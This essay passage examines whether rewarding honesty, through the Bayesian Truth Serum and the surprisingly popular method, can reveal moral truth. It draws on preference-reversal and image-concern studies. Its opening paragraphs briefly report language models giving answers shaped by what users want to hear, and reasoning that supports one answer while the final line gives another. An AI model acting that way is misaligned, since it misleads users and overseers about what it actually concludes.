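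A truthful response is therefore one that doesn't depend on what the user wants to hear. This standard is useful for factual questions, where researchers can check whether a response meets it by removing the user's opinion and asking again. In some responses, the written reasoning supports one answer but the last line gives the other, which resembles a person hiding what she thinks.

On moral questions, it is less clear what the pressure would distort. Even when the user gives no opinion, a model's answer depends on the question's wording and on whether the model may say "it depends", and earlier raters' preferences may also have shaped it. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained models on conversations in which a user asks five questions based on a stereotype. They counted "false" as the right answer every time, so a model that always said "false" would have scored perfectly.

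## What rewarded honesty can and cannot show about ethics

Suppose a survey asks whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive, and a man honestly says no because he believes that lobsters feel nothing. If he learned that lobsters probably feel pain, he might change his mind, so what he sincerely thinks may differ from what he would think on reflection. He might also learn everything about lobsters, still see nothing wrong with boiling them alive, and be mistaken. His answer therefore may not settle what is right, however honest and well informed he is.

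The Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) is designed to elicit only what people sincerely think. Its scores depend only on people's answers and forecasts, so if nearly everyone believes that lobsters feel nothing, the scores will be the same whether or not that belief is true. A reward may lead people to think harder before they answer, but someone who reasons longer from a false belief will usually reach the same conclusion.

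### Opinions formed while answering

Rewarding honesty makes sense only if respondents have an opinion to be honest about. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, like the baseball umpire in a joke who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". The way a researcher asks affects the result.

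Much of the evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money. The players first chose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other a small chance of a large one. For example:

- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
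- 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Later, the players saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The researchers used the same Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure as with the mug, so players did best by naming their true minimums.

The players had good reason to be honest, but their choices and their prices often ranked the same bets in opposite orders. When both bets were favourable, players chose the safer one 229 times. In 185 of those cases (81 per cent), they later put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite inconsistency occurred in only 10 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the riskier bet, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic call the source of the bias "cognitive, not motivational". They think people naming a price start from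 the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

According to Slovic, these reversals survived stronger incentives and an experiment that two economists designed to discredit the psychologists' work. Two other teams did eliminate them, in markets where participants repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A respondent who answers one question about euthanasia gets no such training. Even if she did, she could become consistent by changing either her choices or her prices to fit the other, and the training wouldn't show which she really believed in.

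Questions with moral content produce reversals too. In an experiment Slovic describes, 67 per cent of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Even if a researcher used BTS and got honest answers to both versions, a government would still not know whether people think the extra lives are worth the money.

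But an opinion formed on the spot need not be arbitrary. *Values and preferences defining preference construction* distinguishes preferences that change with the context from preferences that people calculate when asked. Few people know offhand what 17 times 24 is, but everyone who works it out correctly gets the same answer. In the same way, someone who has never thought about lobsters may work out an opinion from a settled view about cruelty. A researcher could check by asking the question in several ways. If a person's answers agree, she probably has a stable view, even if she had never put it into words before.

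### Honest answers and considered ones

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest from true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she were fully informed and reasoned carefully, much like Arneson's ideally considered preferences. Harsanyi was writing about behaviour, but a sincere survey answer can have all the faults of a manifest preference.

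Harsanyi also distinguished moral preferences from personal ones. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he would have to compare capitalism and socialism as if he had an equal chance of ending up in any social position under either. In a survey on which system is better, some people will answer from their own position and others from an impartial one. BTS can't distinguish these answers, because both kinds can be honest.

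Even a fully informed preference may not settle what is right. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to define the good of society by people's true preferences, but he excluded sadism, envy and malice. If a man would still want to see his neighbour suffer after learning all the facts and thinking carefully, that is his true preference, but Harsanyi would have given it no weight.

Researchers can try to elicit more considered opinions by giving people information, time and opposing arguments before they answer. Slovic and two colleagues recommend something similar for surveys on the environment, where respondents would work through the things they value one by one. They compare the survey designers to architects who help to build a defensible set of values, rather than archaeologists who uncover what is already there. An organiser could still use BTS at the end to discourage people from misreporting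 the opinions they had reached, but the score couldn't show whether the information was accurate or the arguments fair.

### A dissenter who does better by lying

BTS can also fail to reward sincere opinions when people who give the same answer draw different conclusions from it, as with the experts and laymen at the art exhibition. This could happen on moral questions whenever a minority tends to take the opposite side from the majority.

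Suppose that 80 per cent of a town's residents are mainstream and 20 per cent are dissenters. A survey asks a question that is new to them, such as whether it is wrong to edit the genes of embryos. Opinion could have settled in either of two ways, which everyone considers equally likely:

| | Mainstream leans yes | Mainstream leans no |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream residents who think yes | 70% | 30% |
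| Dissenters who think yes | 20% | 80% |
| All residents who think yes | 60% | 40% |

Before considering her own opinion, a dissenter expects 50 per cent of residents to think yes. If she thinks yes herself, she infers by Bayes's rule that there is an 80 per cent chance the mainstream leans no, and she lowers her estimate to 44 per cent. A mainstream resident who thinks yes raises his estimate to 54 per cent.

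If everyone is honest, "yes" has an information score of about +0.15 when the mainstream leans yes and −0.18 when it leans no. For "no", the two scores are the other way round. Two people who both think yes therefore expect different rewards:

| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream resident who thinks yes | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Dissenter who thinks yes | −0.11 | +0.08 |

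The mainstream resident does best by telling the truth, but the dissenter does best by lying. A dissenter who thinks no has an equally strong reason to say yes. If all the dissenters followed these incentives while the mainstream stayed honest, the survey could record 72 per cent of residents saying yes when only 60 per cent thought so, making the town look more united than it was.

The remedy is again to ask people which group they belong to and score each combination as a separate answer. A dissenter who thinks yes would then expect these scores:

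| What she reports | Expected information score |
|---|---|
| Dissenter, yes | +0.16 |
| Mainstream, no | +0.13 |
| Mainstream, yes | −0.28 |
| Dissenter, no | −0.53 |

Honesty now earns her the highest score, but only by 0.02 points. At $1.50 a point, the rate in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, she would lose about 3 cents by posing as a mainstream resident whose honest answer is no.

The remedy also becomes impractical if many differences between respondents matter. People's views on embryos might depend on their religion, their politics, whether they have children, whether a genetic disease runs in their family and whether they trust doctors. Five yes-or-no questions about these traits, plus a yes-or-no opinion, have 64 possible combinations of answers. Respondents would have to forecast the share of people who give each combination. A survey of 200 people would also average only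 about three people per combination, far too few for Prelec's proof to apply.

Researchers never learn of some differences between respondents. A woman may not want to tell a researcher that she ended a pregnancy, although this shapes both her opinion and her idea of how many people share it. Other respondents don't know why they hold a view. *Collective Revelation* describes methods like BTS as assuming that independent random events determine people's opinions and that all the respondents know the odds. That may be roughly right for the paper's example, a preference between red and white wine. But people often get their moral opinions from parents, preachers and friends, so a respondent may know a lot about opinion in her own circle and very little about opinion elsewhere.

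### Polls, approval and self-image

Well-publicised polls also weaken the incentive to be honest about the best-known moral controversies. Suppose everyone has seen a poll on the death penalty and is unsure only whether 61 or 67 per cent of people support it. A supporter then expects to score 0.008 points more for answering truthfully than for lying, or a little over 1 cent at 1.50 dollars a point. To make the difference worth a dollar, the organiser would have to pay nearly 120 dollars a point. The incentive would be larger if respondents thought that many people had lied to the pollsters, because they would be less certain what people would say in a survey that rewarded honesty.

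A reward of a cent or two has to compete with the wish to be a good person, or to look like one. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) studied how this wish affects choices with real consequences. About 700 people chose between money for themselves and a donation of 350 euros, enough to treat five tuberculosis patients in India and save one life on average. Some could take 100 euros or make the donation. Others said which they would choose at each amount from 0 to 200 euros, and a random draw decided which amount counted. Within each group, some people chose anonymously, while others knew that people would see and judge their choices. The table shows how many would give up 100 euros to save a life.

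| | Anonymous | Seen by others |
|---|---|---|
| Single offer | 59% | 63% |
| List of prices | 48% | 72% |

The list of prices works like Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's procedure, which rewards honesty if people care only about the money and the patients. Yet with the list, the share who chose to save a life was 24 percentage points higher when others were watching, compared with 4 points higher with the single offer. The difference between the methods fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it needs a larger test. When 366 other people chose between money and a university voucher, which has little to do with morality, the two methods gave similar results.

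Bénabou and colleagues explain why a list can make it cheap to look generous. Suppose the donation is worth 60 euros to a woman. Turning down a guaranteed 100 euros to make it would cost her 40. With the list, she can claim that she would turn down anything up to 100 euros, and she loses only if the random price falls between 60 and 100. That happens one time in five, and her average loss is then 20 euros, so her expected loss is 4 euros.

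Lying to a BTS survey can cost even less. The dissenter in the example would give up 3 cents to hide her view, and the supporter of the death penalty about 1 cent. An anonymous respondent has no audience, but she may still care about her own opinion of herself. In a review of research on self-image, Bénabou and Henkel connect it with hypothetical bias and self-deception, but also with a preference for telling the truth. A person who wants to think of herself as kind may shade her answer on a moral question despite losing a few cents, and one who wants to think of herself as honest may answer truthfully without being paid.

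### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec later argued that the surprisingly common answers BTS rewards are also more likely to be correct. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking everyone in a group to answer a question and predict the group's answers, then selecting the surprisingly popular answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

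One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, and even those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The group therefore overestimated how many people would say yes, which made "no" surprisingly popular. Most people also said yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, and more of them did so than the group had predicted.

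Giving more weight to confident people wouldn't have helped, because both sides were about equally sure of themselves. Prelec and colleagues use simplified versions of the two questions to show that votes and confidence can be identical when the correct answers are different:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
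| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In this model, everyone knows that 95 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67 per cent would if it were not. They aren't certain whether it is, so each person forecasts a figure between the two. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 67 per cent say yes, which is lower than anyone's forecast. The same reasoning works for any question with two answers, as long as each answer is more common when it is correct than when it is wrong. People who allow for both possibilities will then underestimate how many give the correct answer.

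Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but 14 per cent for general knowledge, where most forecasts were close to an even split and so seldom overturned the majority. On the 290 questions where people also reported their confidence, the method made 24 per cent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

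The artworks show how the method can help when experts share a bias. Most works are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a painting will usually guess a low price. For a work worth 100,000 dollars, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of saying it was worth more than 30,000, but a majority of the panel said so only 10 per cent of the time. The professionals also expected few people to choose a high price, so the surprisingly popular method would select one if only about 25 per cent of them chose it.

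These results are good, but the method is generally guaranteed to work only when there are two possible answers, as Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) point out in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*. Many moral questions have more. Lying, for example, could be always, sometimes or never wrong. In their experiment on the prices of digital collectibles, a method that used people's degrees of belief, and some people's estimates of the average belief, did better than this one. But Chen and colleagues assume that most people's information is largely independent, which they say would be a poor assumption in politics if everyone relied on the same few news sources. It could be equally poor in a town where everyone grew up in the same church.

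People can also manipulate the result. Suppose 40 per cent of respondents think it is wrong to eat meat, and everyone honestly expects the figure to be 45 per cent. If those who think it wrong all forecast 20 per cent instead, the average forecast falls to 35 and their view becomes surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest using BTS to discourage this, because it penalises bad forecasts. With the prediction score at full weight, each person who did this would lose about 0.10 points, or 15 cents at 1.50 dollars a point. A committed vegetarian might accept that loss to change the result.

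### Whether it could find moral truth

The researchers could look up the answer to every question in those tests, in an atlas, a biopsy report or a record of prices. Prelec and colleagues think the method could also work on questions that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a different policy. It could find moral truth only if there is such a truth and people closer to it are better at predicting other people's errors, as those who knew about Harrisburg were.

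Suppose 20 per cent of people in a society that practises slavery think it is wrong. They know that their view is unpopular and predict that 15 per cent of people share it. The other 80 per cent rarely hear anyone object and predict 5 per cent. The average prediction is 7 per cent, well below the actual 20 per cent, so "wrong" is surprisingly popular and the method gives the right answer.

But a sect that considers all music sinful could get the same result. Suppose its members make up 5 per cent of the population and correctly forecast that 5 per cent of people share their view, while everyone else has barely heard of them and forecasts 1 per cent. The average forecast is 1.2 per cent, below the actual 5 per cent, so the sect's view is surprisingly popular too. Members of any small group with an unusual opinion are likely to know that most people disagree with them, and outsiders are likely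 to underestimate the group's size. For state capitals, we can check an atlas to see whether the minority knows something or is merely isolated.

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. An optimistic realist could argue that people come closer to moral truth by reasoning and by hearing from those who suffer under existing customs. Someone who grew up thinking women should not vote and later changed her mind understands the view she gave up, and can probably predict how many people still hold it. Those who never questioned it may not realise how many others have. If moral progress usually happens this way, a surprisingly popular moral answer is weak evidence of the truth. It is weak because people who convert to false views also understand the views they left behind.

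A pessimistic realist could accept that there is a moral truth but doubt that people's opinions depend on it. If people mostly believe what suits their interests or what their parents taught them, the same number would think slavery acceptable whether or not it was. In that case the argument from Philadelphia fails, because it requires each answer to be more common when it is correct. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. A whole society can have misleading moral evidence, for instance if it has never allowed enslaved people to speak for themselves.

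Anti-realists deny that moral claims are true independently of people's attitudes, but they would disagree about what the method shows. Some think a moral claim only expresses an attitude. On that view, the surprisingly popular answer shows which attitude is more common than people predict, and there is no further fact to find. If what is right depends on what a society accepts, a simple count of opinions is more relevant than a comparison with forecasts. Other anti-realists think that what is right is whatever people would agree on after ideal reflection. The method could be of some use to them, but only if people who have reflected more also predict others' opinions better.

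Researchers could partly test that last condition. They could record people's opinions and forecasts on a moral question, give them several days of information and discussion, and see whether opinion moves towards the answer that was surprisingly popular at the start. Repeated success would suggest that the method can predict what people think on reflection. It wouldn't prove that they were right, since discussion can lead a group to a wrong answer.

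The method is better suited to the factual questions behind moral disagreements. Whether lobsters feel pain is one such question, and some people know more about it than others. If biologists who have studied lobsters know the evidence and how few people are aware of it, their answer could be surprisingly popular for the same reason that "no" was for Philadelphia. The man in the survey would then have better information, but he would still have to decide whether causing pain to a lobster is wrong.

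### What a survey without rewards would do

Supporters of BTS can fairly reply that ordinary surveys have most of these faults. People paid a flat fee also form opinions on the spot, rely on false beliefs and try to look good. Ordinary surveys can't discover moral truth either, and few people reject opinion polls for that reason. If the aim is only to learn what people sincerely think, a method that sometimes makes them more honest could be worth using.

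This reply is mostly right, but a flat fee never rewards lying more than honesty. The dissenter with a view on embryos would earn the same for either answer, but under BTS without the question about groups, she expects to lose 0.19 points by being honest. Few respondents would work this out, and the trials suggest that people react more to the promise of a reward for honesty than to the scores. The risk is greater if the organiser shows people their scores and asks many similar questions, because dissenters could then learn to hide their views.

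The reply is stronger when the alternative is a bonus for agreement. In the earlier example, either 5 or 25 per cent of people hold an opinion, and someone who holds it expects about 22 per cent of others to share it. If a researcher paid her 1 dollar for matching another respondent, she would expect 22 cents for telling the truth and 78 cents for hiding her view. Under BTS, she expects an information score of +0.23 for telling the truth and −0.08 for hiding her view. Many people with unpopular moral opinions are in her position. BTS gives them a reason to answer honestly, as Prelec intended, provided that they understand or trust it and that a few cents are enough to motivate them.

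The forecasts are also useful on their own. If 40 per cent of a town's residents think the death penalty is wrong, but residents predict on average that 15 per cent do, many who hold this view underestimate how many others share it. Researchers can learn this from a survey that pays everyone a flat fee, without calculating any scores.
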